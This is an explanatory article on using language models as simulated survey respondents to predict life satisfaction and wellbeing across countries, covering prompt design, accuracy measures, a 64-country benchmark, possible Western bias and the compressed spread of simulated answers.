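# Language Models as Synthetic Survey Respondents on Wellbeing Across Cultures

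## What synthetic respondents are and what wellbeing surveys ask

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. The model is usually a general-purpose one, like those behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a large body of text to produce likely continuations of its input. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes many different people to the model, say a thousand, one at a time, and treats the answers as a stand-in for a population. Political scientists tried this first, on American voters, and market researchers soon followed. A smaller group of studies has since applied it to wellbeing, meaning how satisfied people are with their lives and what they think makes a life go well. Some of these studies cover dozens of countries.

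### From a profile to a population

A synthetic respondent starts with a profile, the description of a person that goes into the prompt. A researcher can copy profiles from the records of a real survey, one for each person who took part, or invent them. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of the statistics behind these methods, that copied profiles fix the mix of people in advance, such as the proportions of farmers and pensioners. If the profiles are invented, the researcher needs to check the mix as well as the answers.

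Profiles also differ a lot in how much they contain. Some give only an age, a sex and a country. The most detailed are what Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call a "digital twin", built from one person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. The extra material can help, though conducting interviews adds to the cost. Hou and Wang cite an experiment with 1,052 American adults in which a model given only demographics correctly predicted 60.4% of a person's held-out survey answers. Interviews and earlier survey answers together raised that to 72.8%. When the participants were asked again, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

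Next comes the prompt. A short one for a life satisfaction question might read:

> Answer as the following person. I am a 34-year-old woman and I live in Ghana. I finished secondary school, I am married with two children, and I run a market stall. My household earns a little less than most. How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days? Give one number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied) and nothing else.

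This wording has the model answer as the woman. The alternative is to ask for a prediction about her: "Consider a woman of 34 who lives in Ghana. How satisfied would she say she is?" Wang (2026) tested both in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, calling them first-person and third-person framing. The two could plausibly give different results, since the first is closer to acting and the second to forecasting. For Qwen, one of the two small models in the experiment, Wang found no detectable difference in how well the answers matched individuals. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used the third person in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*. Their prompts list a respondent's traits and then ask how satisfied "this person" is.

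Real prompts are often less tidy than this. One printed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is a survey respondent and, a few lines later, asks it to predict the respondent's most likely answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common prompt types, which combine three ways of setting up the role (direct address, third person, or a mock interview) with three ways of conveying who the person is. A prompt can describe "a Hispanic woman", list gender and ethnicity as separate attributes, or give only a name like Ms. Garcia and let the model infer gender and ethnicity from it.

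The researcher then has to turn the model's reply into data. Usually the prompt asks for only a number and a program extracts it, but this can fail. When Wang gave the third-person prompt to a small Llama model, 23% of the responses were unusable because they contained no number or one far outside the scale. Other researchers let the model write freely and convert the text afterwards. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial version, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, that rates each free-text reply by how close it comes to a set of reference statements. Researchers can also skip individuals altogether and ask the model what share of a population would pick each option, which Hou and Wang class as a forecast of totals. Because this method doesn't simulate individuals, it can't show how one person's answers relate to each other.

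The researcher then repeats the procedure, normally once per profile. Wang drew 685 people from each of 30 countries and asked the model 42 questions for each person, or 863,100 answers for a single combination of model and prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's answers are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues set it to zero, at which the same profile should get the same answer each time. Wang set it to 0.7, at which the same profile can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next.

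The last step is to aggregate, most often into an average for each country. That average depends on two things, the share of people in each group and the typical answer within each group:

country average = Σ (share of group *k*) × (average answer in group *k*)

A simulation can get the mix of profiles or their answers wrong, and Hou and Wang show that the two errors can cancel. Suppose half a country lives in cities and rates its life 7 on average, while the rural half averages 5. The country's true average is 6. Suppose a simulation uses 80% city profiles, which average 6.5, and 20% rural profiles, which average 4. Its overall average is also 6 (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 4), even though the population shares and both group averages are wrong. Running the simulation more times does not help, because repetition only gives a steadier estimate of what the model would answer, which may be far from what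 people would answer.

### Where the method came from and why people want it

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, thousands of first-person backstories built from real participants in American political surveys. The simulated answers followed the human patterns closely enough that the researchers recommended using the method to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for human subjects. They took the backstories from representative surveys because the people who write on the internet, and so supply the training text, are not a representative sample of any country's population.

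The obvious attraction of synthetic respondents is their low cost. In one of their studies, Argyle and colleagues simulated the votes of 15,626 survey participants for $75, about half a cent each. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a grant of £1 million for the 2026 British wave of a single international survey. The gap is enormous, though it overstates the savings, because the simulation relied on profiles that an expensive human survey had already collected.

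Fieldwork, the collecting of answers from real people, is also getting harder. *Survey response rates in European comparative surveys* (Jabkowski and Cichocki, 2025) examined 753 national surveys in 36 European countries from 1999 to 2018 and found that response rates fell steadily, whatever the country or survey programme. *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, reports that with two months of fieldwork left, the response rate was 28% for face-to-face interviews and 39% for self-completed questionnaires.

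Some places have hardly any wellbeing data. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of its member countries, which are mostly rich, collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative surveys. Coverage is patchy elsewhere, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute to expense, logistics and, in some countries, political resistance to asking at all. Their study of 64 countries includes four from sub-Saharan Africa. Hullman and colleagues add that some researchers hope to use models to simulate small or hard-to-reach groups and to run longer questionnaires, since a model does not get tired.

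Countries with few surveys often have little text online, so the demand for simulated answers is greatest where a model has the least text to learn from. Whether simulation could ever justify giving up fieldwork is disputed.

### What the questions ask

"Wellbeing" covers several kinds of survey question, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. The OECD's guidelines split subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense of living well, with meaning and purpose).

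Life satisfaction is the most common form of life evaluation. The World Values Survey's version, which *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) quotes in full, asks "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" and records the answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The OECD recommends nearly the same words with a scale from 0 to 10, and a large British household survey uses 1 to 7. A comparison can end up mixing these scales. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, for instance, took their human data from the World Values Survey but asked the models for a number from 0 to 10.

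The ladder question, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, is another way to measure life evaluation, and it doesn't use the word "satisfied". *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording that the polling company Gallup uses. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and pick the step on which they stand now. Each person judges their present life against their own idea of the best one.

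Questions about feelings are much narrower. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes a set on how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday, from "not at all" to "all of the time". One person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. To measure purpose, the OECD asks to what extent people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. A parent of a newborn might accurately report both an exhausting, worried day and a very worthwhile life. Other questions cover satisfaction with particular areas of life, such as health, safety, personal relationships or standard of living.

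None of these questions is about what a good life consists of. A widow in a village and an engineer in a city might both answer 7, the widow because her children live nearby and she has her faith, and the engineer because he has no debts and can leave his job whenever he likes. A model could predict both answers correctly and still be unable to predict either reason. To learn about the components of wellbeing, meaning the things people think make a life go well, a researcher has to ask respondents how important family or freedom is, which of two lives is better, or how they would describe a good life in their own words.

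One indirect way to identify the components is to check which facts about people go along with high satisfaction. Oparina and colleagues did this with over a million respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that social relationships, health and material conditions were consistently among the best predictors. But people would not necessarily name a good predictor as essential, and they may value something highly even though it predicts very little, perhaps because nearly everyone around them has it.

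Most tests of synthetic respondents concern people's satisfaction rather than their priorities. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used data from the World Values Survey, which asks people how important family, friends, leisure and work are to them. They gave the models those answers as part of each person's profile and had them predict the person's satisfaction score. They did not test whether the models could predict the priorities themselves.

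Researchers often compare synthetic respondents' answers with human answers from two surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. The World Values Survey has questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, by the Policy Institute at King's count, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. The European Social Survey interviews fresh samples every two years in about 30 countries, with at least 1,500 people aged 15 or over in each, according to FORS's *European Social Survey in a nutshell*. It asks about both life satisfaction and happiness. Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) explain in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* that from the 2027–28 round the survey will drop face-to-face interviewing as its standard method, and people will fill in the questionnaire online or on paper.

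### How to score a simulation

Suppose five people in one country rate their lives, and a model simulates each of them from a profile.

| Person | Real answer | Simulated answer | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6.4** | **6.4** | **2** |

The simulation matches the country average exactly, but its predictions for individuals are poor. Their mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction, is 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Guessing 7 for everyone, without a model, would give an error of 2.2. An error figure therefore means little without a statistical baseline, which is a simple method, such as a regression or a regional average, run on the same people.

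The standard deviation measures spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is 2.73 for the real answers and 0.49 for the simulated ones. Dividing the second by the first gives a standard deviation ratio of 0.18, where 1 would mean equal spread. A ratio below 1 is called compression, and many studies of simulated answers report it. Compression can distort the share of people who score 4 or lower, which the OECD recommends reporting as a measure of low life satisfaction. That share is one in five in the real data and zero in the simulation.

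Correlation measures whether high values in one set of answers go with high values in the other, and low with low. It runs from −1 (a perfectly reversed pattern) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Computed across the people within one country, it shows how well the model distinguishes more satisfied people from less satisfied ones, and it is a main test of individual-level accuracy. In the example it is 0.78, because the model gave its two 7s to the two happiest people. If it had given them to A and B instead, the average would still be 6.4 and the standard deviation still 0.49, but the within-country correlation would fall to −0.87.

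The between-country correlation is calculated from each country's real and simulated averages. If three countries have real averages of 5, 6.5 and 8 and simulated averages of 6.2, 6.5 and 6.8, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the gap between the top and bottom countries has shrunk from 3 points to 0.6. Adding a point to every simulated average would not change the correlation either. The correlation shows how closely the simulated averages rise and fall with the real ones, so errors in the averages themselves need to be reported separately.

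The two correlations can be very different. A model that gave everyone in a country the same score could rank countries very well while containing no information about who in each country is doing badly. Pooling people from all countries into one calculation hides this, because differences between countries then look like accuracy about individuals. Wang avoids the problem by subtracting each country's average before pooling.

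Individual correlation can also be high because the profile already contains the answer. An early version of Wang's profiles happened to include how many people the respondent could discuss intimate matters with, which was also one of the survey questions. Simulated and real answers to that question correlated at 0.85, but removing the fact from the profiles lowered the correlation to 0.04.

Even an excellent method should not be expected to predict life satisfaction with a correlation near 1. Oparina and colleagues gave their best statistical models up to about 450 facts per person, and the models explained roughly 30% of the variation between people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. Conventional models with fewer facts usually explain at most 15%, or a correlation of about 0.39. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be a remarkably good result for synthetic respondents based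 on demographic profiles.

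## Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

The most detailed cross-country test of synthetic respondents on life satisfaction appeared in the journal PNAS in November 2025. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four language models the profiles of 64,000 real people, asked how satisfied each person was with life, and compared the replies with the people's own answers. The models got the broad pattern right, predicting lower satisfaction for sick or unemployed people than for healthy people with jobs. But they predicted individuals' answers less accurately than a regression did, and they predicted almost no difference between countries.

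### How the benchmark worked

The profiles came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022). The researchers picked 1,000 respondents at random from each of 64 countries, so small countries count as much as large ones. Each profile contained the country and up to 46 other facts. About half of these described the person's circumstances, such as age, marital status, education, occupation, income, health, and whether the household had recently gone without food or medicine. The rest were mostly attitudes, including how important family, work and God were to the person, whether they trusted the police and the press, and how corrupt they thought their country was. One item, perceived freedom, recorded how much choice and control people felt they had over their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10.

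Many of these facts can be learned only through long interviews. No government register records how much control people feel they have over their lives, for example. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can predict one missing answer from dozens of others in the same questionnaire, which should be much easier than describing a country with no survey data.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, cheap enough to run 64,000 times, although the paper calls them state-of-the-art. By the end of 2026 they were several generations old, so their errors may not carry over to newer models.

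The researchers used two kinds of regression as a statistical baseline. Ordinary regression gives every fact in the profile a weight and adds up the results, while lasso regression does the same but drops the facts that contribute little. The researchers fitted both to the real satisfaction answers of 80% of the sample, about 51,000 people, and then had the regressions and the language models predict the answers of the remaining 20%.

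### How far off the predictions were

The table gives the mean absolute error for each method, with the average and standard deviation of the answers. The averages and standard deviations come from the appendix to an earlier version of the study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*.

| | Mean absolute error | Average answer | Standard deviation |
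|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | – | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| Regression (both kinds) | 1.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | between 1.57 and 1.80 | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 | 6.00 | 1.19 |

Gemma's average error was 0.43 points (31%) larger than the regression's. The researchers compare this gap to how much losing a job or getting married changes life satisfaction. The comparison is rather loose, because 0.43 is a difference between two average errors, not a change in anyone's life satisfaction.

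A more useful comparison would be with guessing 7 for everyone. The published results don't include the average error for this constant guess, but it can be estimated. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the middle is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.8 points here. Real satisfaction answers are lopsided, so this is only approximate, but it suggests that Gemma, with 46 facts about each person, did about as well as the constant guess, and that the errors of GPT and Llama were roughly halfway between those of the constant guess and the regression. Much of Gemma's error arose because its average answer was a full point too low.

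The regression had an advantage over the models because it was fitted to about 51,000 real satisfaction answers, enough to estimate the average (about 7) and how much each fact in the profile matters. The models were given no answers from this sample and had to rely on their training text. The researchers also split the sample at random, so the regression was fitted to other people from the same countries as those in the test. It may have been at a disadvantage in one respect, since its listed inputs do not include the country. The result shows that a regression is the better choice for anyone who already has a large sample of real answers. But people mostly want synthetic respondents for places with no such sample, where a regression would have no local answers to fit. A regression fitted to 63 countries and tested on the 64th would be closer to the models' position.

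Other researchers have found the same ordering with simpler baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, compared language models with a lookup based on demographic groups, which also relies on real human answers. On questions from an American survey, the best model only tied with the lookup. On values questions from the World Values Survey, every model that had to give a single answer matched the real answers 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less often than the lookup did.

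The mismatch of scales, 1 to 10 in the survey and 0 to 10 in the prompt, also affects the errors, because the researchers compared the two sets of scores directly. If a model used the whole 0–10 range, its replies could be converted to the survey's scale as 1 + 0.9 × the reply, so a 6 would become 6.4 and a 2 would become 2.8. This would raise Gemma's average from 6.0 to 6.4, closer to the true average, and GPT's from 6.9 to 7.2, slightly further away. But it isn't clear that the replies should be converted, because none of the four models ever replied 0. The lowest reply was 1 from GPT, Claude and Llama, and 2 from Gemma. The regression didn't have this problem because it was fitted to answers already on the survey's scale. A shift of 0.3 or 0.4 points is about as large as the gap between the models and the regression, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

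All the methods made their largest errors on the least satisfied people, those who had answered 4 or lower, whom a government would most want to find. They made their smallest errors on people who had answered 6 to 8. This pattern was stronger for the language models than for the regressions. It is partly unavoidable, because many people who rate their lives at 2 have ordinary profiles, and the best guess for an ordinary profile is 6 or 7.

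For the same reason, the low standard deviations in the table are not a fault in themselves. If a regression explains 30% of the variation between people, about as much as the best statistical models did in the work of Oparina and colleagues, the standard deviation of its predictions is √0.3, or about 0.55, times that of the real answers. The ratios for the four language models were 0.47 to 0.59, so their predictions varied about as much as a very good predictor's would. This does not show whether they predicted higher satisfaction for the people who were actually more satisfied.

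Nobody has yet published the same accuracy figures for newer models, so it is unclear whether they are now as accurate as the regression. Nattavudh Powdthavee, who helped create the benchmark, tested six models from 2026 on the same data, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, this time using the survey's own 1–10 scale. But *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) examines the spread of the answers and reports neither a mean absolute error nor country averages.

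### Which facts the models misjudged

To see how the models used the profiles, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on people's real answers and on each model's answers. Each of the five regressions shows how much satisfaction changes with each fact in the profile when the other facts and the country stay the same. If a model had learned which facts go along with a satisfying life, its regression should look like the human one.

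The largest discrepancies were these:

- **Perceived freedom** goes along strongly with satisfaction in the real answers. All four models gave it too little weight.
- **Income** also counted for too little. Real satisfaction rises steeply from the second to the tenth step of the survey's income ladder, and the simulated rise was much flatter.
- **Education** has a modest or flat relation to real satisfaction once income, health and the rest stay fixed. The models predicted a marked climb with each level of schooling. The earlier version of the study makes an exception for Claude.
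- **Democracy** got too much weight as well. The item here is how important the respondent considers democracy, which has less to do with their satisfaction than the models' answers implied.
- **Unemployment and poor health** lowered satisfaction in both sets of answers, but the models made the drop too large.

Unlike the narrow spread, these are plain mistakes. An excellent predictor would also give less varied answers than people do, but it would get the weights right. The errors could do real damage if somebody used simulated answers to choose between policies. A ministry comparing cash transfers with more years of schooling would see the benefit of the cash understated and that of the schooling overstated. (The real weights are only correlations, so they would not settle the matter either.)

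The researchers think the models' predictions reflect how people write about a good life. A great deal of text presents education as a mark of success, and much Western writing dwells on the misery of unemployment, but comparatively little describes having no say in one's own life. The researchers designed experiments with invented facts, such as having a dinosaur as a companion, to test this idea. The explanation is plausible for education and unemployment but seems weaker for income, since people write at least as much about money as about democracy.

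Perceived freedom may be a special case because part of its link with life satisfaction in the survey data could come from how people fill in questionnaires. The two are questions 48 and 49 in the survey, and both use a scale from 1 to 10. Some people favour high numbers and others avoid the ends of a scale, and these habits would make the two answers agree more than the underlying feelings do. A regression fitted to the survey would capture this effect automatically, while a language model would have little chance to learn it from ordinary text.

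In the 2026 data, Powdthavee found that real respondents' satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up the income ladder, while the six newer models predicted a rise of 0.239 to 0.284. Their slopes were slightly too steep, whereas the older models' slopes had been too flat. This change may not mean that the models have improved, because the 2025 comparison held health, education and dozens of other facts fixed and the 2026 slopes did not. A model that gave too little weight to income and too much to poor health could produce a steep overall slope, because poor people are more often ill.

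### Differences between countries

The same regressions give a "country effect" for each country, which is how much more or less satisfied its people are than Americans with the same income, health, education and so on. Using a different reference country would not change the pattern. In the real answers, these effects ran from −2.1 to +1.0 on a ten-point scale. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, which fits earlier findings on Latin America. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest effects.

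Nearly all of this variation disappeared in the simulated answers. Most country effects were within half a point of zero, and Llama's were within 0.2. The models underpredicted satisfaction in Latin America, placing Mexico, Colombia and Peru level with the United States or below it. They overpredicted satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa. Claude placed Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with the United States or above it, for people in similar circumstances. When the researchers told Claude that people in the region tend to report lower satisfaction, its predictions moved part of the way towards the real answers.

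This is harder to excuse than the narrow spread between individuals. A good prediction for one person has to leave out whatever the profile doesn't reveal, such as a recent bereavement or a happy temperament, but these mostly cancel out over 1,000 people. If Mexicans are reliably more satisfied than their incomes suggest, a good predictor given the country should add that difference to its prediction for every Mexican. The prompts named the country, but this changed the replies very little.

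The actual survey figure for Iraq may be unreliable. Powdthavee noticed that in the same survey wave, Iraqi answers on life satisfaction and income are nearly identical, person by person, and left Iraq out of one of the main comparisons. If the satisfaction data are faulty, part of Iraq's very low country effect is a data error, and the models were partly right not to predict it. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe do not have this problem, so the overall finding still holds.

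Country effects also differ from country averages because they leave out whatever the models got right through people's circumstances. For example, Zimbabweans in the survey are poorer than Americans, and the models lowered their predictions for poor people. The models might therefore look more accurate if simulated averages were compared with real ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report how well these averages correlate across the 64 countries, so the benchmark gives no direct measure of country-level accuracy.

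To see which countries had the largest errors, they took the part of each person's error that the facts in the profile could explain, averaged it by country, and plotted it against four national statistics. Errors were smaller in countries with higher GDP per head, more internet users and a higher score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. They were larger in more unequal countries. A second set of plots covers the part the profiles could not explain, but it is hard to interpret because the text and the caption are inconsistent about whether it shows effects on satisfaction or on the size of the error. According to the text, country effects were lower in less developed countries for three of the models, and mostly unrelated to development for Claude.

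Studies of other subjects have found the same gradient. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had models estimate how willing people in 125 countries think their compatriots are to pay towards climate action. Here the models predicted a national figure from national statistics. They did about as well as regressions, with a correlation of 0.77 and an average error of about 5 percentage points, but were less accurate in poorer and less connected countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested nine open models, most of them older, on 160 values questions in 59 countries. For most of the models, simulated answers matched real ones more closely where GDP per head and internet use were higher. The match was closest for Australia, North America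 and Europe, and among the weakest for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

### Western bias or a pull toward the middle

The usual explanation for this gradient is Western bias, meaning that simulated answers lie closer to those of rich, English-speaking or European populations than to those of the people described. The idea predates the wellbeing studies. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, cites a 2023 finding by Durmus and colleagues that models' answers to international survey questions most resembled opinion in places like the United States and some European and South American countries. In 2024, Qu and Wang found that simulations of the World Values Survey were much worse for populations that were neither Western nor English-speaking. The proposed cause is that most of the text that models learn from comes from rich countries with many internet users.

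Larger errors in poor countries do not prove it, though. Satisfaction varies more among people with low incomes than among those with middle incomes, so even a fair method should make larger errors in poor countries. The benchmark's plots show the four language models but not the regression. If the regression's errors also grew as development fell, part of the gradient would come from people in less developed countries being harder to predict.

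Errors also depend on a model's typical answer. For GPT and Llama, errors were smallest for the Netherlands and largest for Ethiopia. For Gemma, they were smallest for Iraq and largest for Mexico. Gemma's result makes sense because its answers average 6.0, and a low guess is more accurate for an unhappy country than for a happy one. The result would be strange for a model with a Western bias.

The flattened country effects cannot settle the question either. Suppose a model moves every country's average part of the way towards some default value:

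simulated average = (1 − *w*) × real average + *w* × default

Here *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (every country gets the default). Suppose *w* is 0.75 and the true averages are 7.2 for the United States, 5.2 for another country, and 6.8 across all countries. If the default is the American average, the simulated figures are 7.2 for the United States and 6.7 for the other country, a gap of 0.5. If the default is the global average, they are 6.9 and 6.4, again a gap of 0.5. A country effect is a difference between two countries, so the default cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. With either default, a pull of this strength would shrink a real effect of −2.1 to about −0.5, much as in the benchmark.

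The two explanations predict different average levels. If the models default to American answers, the simulated average for the United States should be about right, whereas a global default should pull it toward the average of the other countries. Countries that lie between the American and global averages are also informative, because one default would push their simulated averages up and the other would push them down. GPT and Llama averaged 6.93 and 6.95 over all 64 countries, against a real average of 7.01. A global default would produce this result, but an American default would produce nearly the same one if Americans average about 7, which would make life satisfaction a poor subject for this test. A question on which Americans are far from the global average would work much better.

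One result from the benchmark helps to separate them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues divided the countries into a more and a less developed half and compared how steeply satisfaction rises with income in each. In the real answers, the rise was steeper in the less developed half, where extra money presumably matters more. The models produced almost the same slope in both halves, too flat for the poorer countries and too steep for the richer ones. A model that applied the rich countries' pattern everywhere should have got the rich countries right, so a slope between the two real ones looks more like an average over the whole world. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the training text overrepresents rich countries, but that would not explain why the models' slope was too steep for those countries.

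The evidence for an American default is somewhat better on values questions. Jian and colleagues compared the United States with Iraq, using GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of their nine models. On more than half of the questions, the simulated Iraqi answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. They did not check whether the answers were even closer to the average of all 59 countries. If Americans are nearer to that average than Iraqis are, a pull towards the average would produce the same result. In their main example, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but the model put both at around 40%. That is closer to the real American figure, but too low even for Americans.

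In a second example from the same study, 70% of Americans choose freedom over security, while 90% of Jordanians choose security. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when prompted in English to answer as Jordanians, but gave security 79% when prompted in Arabic. The English answer is closer to the American one, but neither default can explain it, since no mixture of real populations would choose freedom every time. This is a single question, which the researchers picked because the two countries differ so sharply. Across 27 countries, prompts in the local language usually improved accuracy, though they reduced it for some models and languages.

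*Beyond WEIRD* (2025; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) found mixed evidence of Western bias when GPT-4 simulated survey participants in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women in the labour force, not wellbeing. Simulated and human answers were reasonably similar on average in each country, and the correlations between them tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states, as Western bias would predict. But the simulated participants were also more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, and this skew was smaller in the Gulf states than in the United States. If GPT-4 had been giving American answers for everybody, the progressive skew should have been large in Saudi Arabia and absent in the United States.

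Some of the models' answers are more progressive than even Americans' answers, which suggests that some defaults come from how companies train models to behave rather than from any country's opinions. Ziaei found a clear example in a survey question on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o answered 1 for every respondent in every country, and so did a version of Llama that Ziaei had fine-tuned on survey data. The most common human answer is also 1, but the Kenyan average is 3.44.

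Ziaei also followed one family of models through its training, using 12 countries and six questions. The original Llama model, which had only learned to continue text, produced equally varied answers for Western and other countries. After the model was trained to follow instructions, its answers kept 81% of the human spread in Western countries and 43% elsewhere. Average errors in the two groups of countries were similar for nearly all the models Ziaei tested, which conflicts with the gradient in the benchmark. If a shortage of text from poor countries fully explained the gap in spread, the original model should already have shown that gap. But noise may have hidden it, because the original model's answers varied more than real people's everywhere, and such noise can make any population look diverse.

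Some of the models' errors on the benchmark don't fit a pull towards any default. Moving Mexico part of the way towards the American or global average would leave it above the United States, yet some models put it below. The models may have used wealth as a guide. Mexico is poorer than the United States, so a rule that richer places are happier would put it lower, even after the profile had accounted for each person's income. Such a rule would fail badly in Latin America. It would not explain why Claude rated African countries as highly as the United States, so the models may not all have made the same mistake.

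A study within China supports the idea. In *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answer in Chinese as 2,943 invented people from seven regions, each described only by province, age and gender. They compared the results with a national survey that asks people how happy they are on a scale from 0 to 10.

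| Region | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 7.71 | 6.24 |
| North | 7.64 | 6.46 |
| Central | 7.52 | 6.28 |
| East | 7.49 | 6.52 |
| Southwest | 7.14 | 6.34 |
| Northwest | 7.13 | 6.23 |
| South | 6.95 | 6.51 |

The simulated and surveyed regional averages are practically uncorrelated (about −0.15), although the researchers describe the patterns as broadly similar. The happiest region in the survey, the Northeast, has the second-lowest simulated average, and the least happy, the South, has the second-highest. The simulated averages are also a point too low overall and cover less than half the real range. Ke and colleagues suggest that the model rated the prosperous East too highly, relative to other regions, because it relied on economic conditions and neglected things like community ties, which they think may explain the Northeast's high score in the survey.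 With seven regions and about 420 people in each, the survey's ranking is uncertain in places, but the Northeast is clearly ahead of the South. The model is Chinese and was prompted in Chinese, so an American default would not explain why it reversed the two.

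## Comparing simulated populations with real ones

A simulation can get a country's average answer right and still misrepresent how much its people differ. Researchers who check the spread of simulated answers usually find compression, meaning that the answers vary less than human answers do. How serious this is depends on how the answers will be used.

### How much narrower the answers are

In September 2026, for *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The profiles came from the same World Values Survey wave as the 64-country benchmark and contained similar facts. Each model gave one whole number from 1 to 10 for each person.

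Powdthavee grouped people by where they placed their household on a ten-step income ladder and calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction within each group. The figures below are averages over the ten groups, weighted by the number of real people in each. Grouping by income removes the variation that comes from rich people being more satisfied than poor people on average. Variation between countries remains, since every group includes people from all over the world.

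| | Standard deviation within income groups | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2.17 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Answers from five of the six models had less than half the spread of the human answers. Gemini's had three quarters of it, but the models ran under different conditions. Powdthavee used each company's default randomness settings, which may differ, and switched off step-by-step reasoning for GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen but not for Gemini.

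### Which groups vary most

Compression would matter less if it shrank every group's spread in the same proportion, because comparisons between groups would still hold. Among real respondents, poor people's answers vary more than rich people's. The standard deviation falls by about 0.11 points with each step up the income scale, except at the top step, where it rises.

Standard deviations also fell from poorer to richer groups in all six models, but the raw figures are hard to compare with the human ones. Suppose the human standard deviation is 3 in a poor group and 2 in a rich group, while a model's are 1.5 and 1. The human figure falls by 1 and the model's by only 0.5, even though the poor group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the rich group's in both cases. Powdthavee therefore divided each group's standard deviation by the average for the same source. If the two groups are equally large,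 the human average is 2.5 and the model's is 1.25, so both sources get 1.2 for the poor group and 0.8 for the rich one. A model with a standard deviation of 1.25 in both groups would get 1 for each, which would show that it had not reproduced the fall.

On this normalised measure, the models reproduced most of the human pattern. In the poorest group, human answers vary 45% more than the human average, and Claude's vary 58% more than Claude's own average. On the seventh step, human variation is 15% below average and Claude's is 17% below. The match is worse at the top, where human variation is about average and Claude's is 22% above. Claude and DeepSeek came very close to the overall human trend, while the other four models exaggerated the contrast between poor and rich. A statistical test across all ten steps found some difference between every model's pattern and the human one.

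The models' answers also varied more among the unemployed and the less educated, as real people's do. The standard deviation for real unemployed people is 1.25 times that for people in work, and the models' ratios ranged from 1.12 to 1.38. The human ratio for people with little schooling compared with graduates is 1.23, and all six models' ratios were also above 1. The largest human ratio, 1.45, compares people who feel little control over their lives with people who feel a lot.

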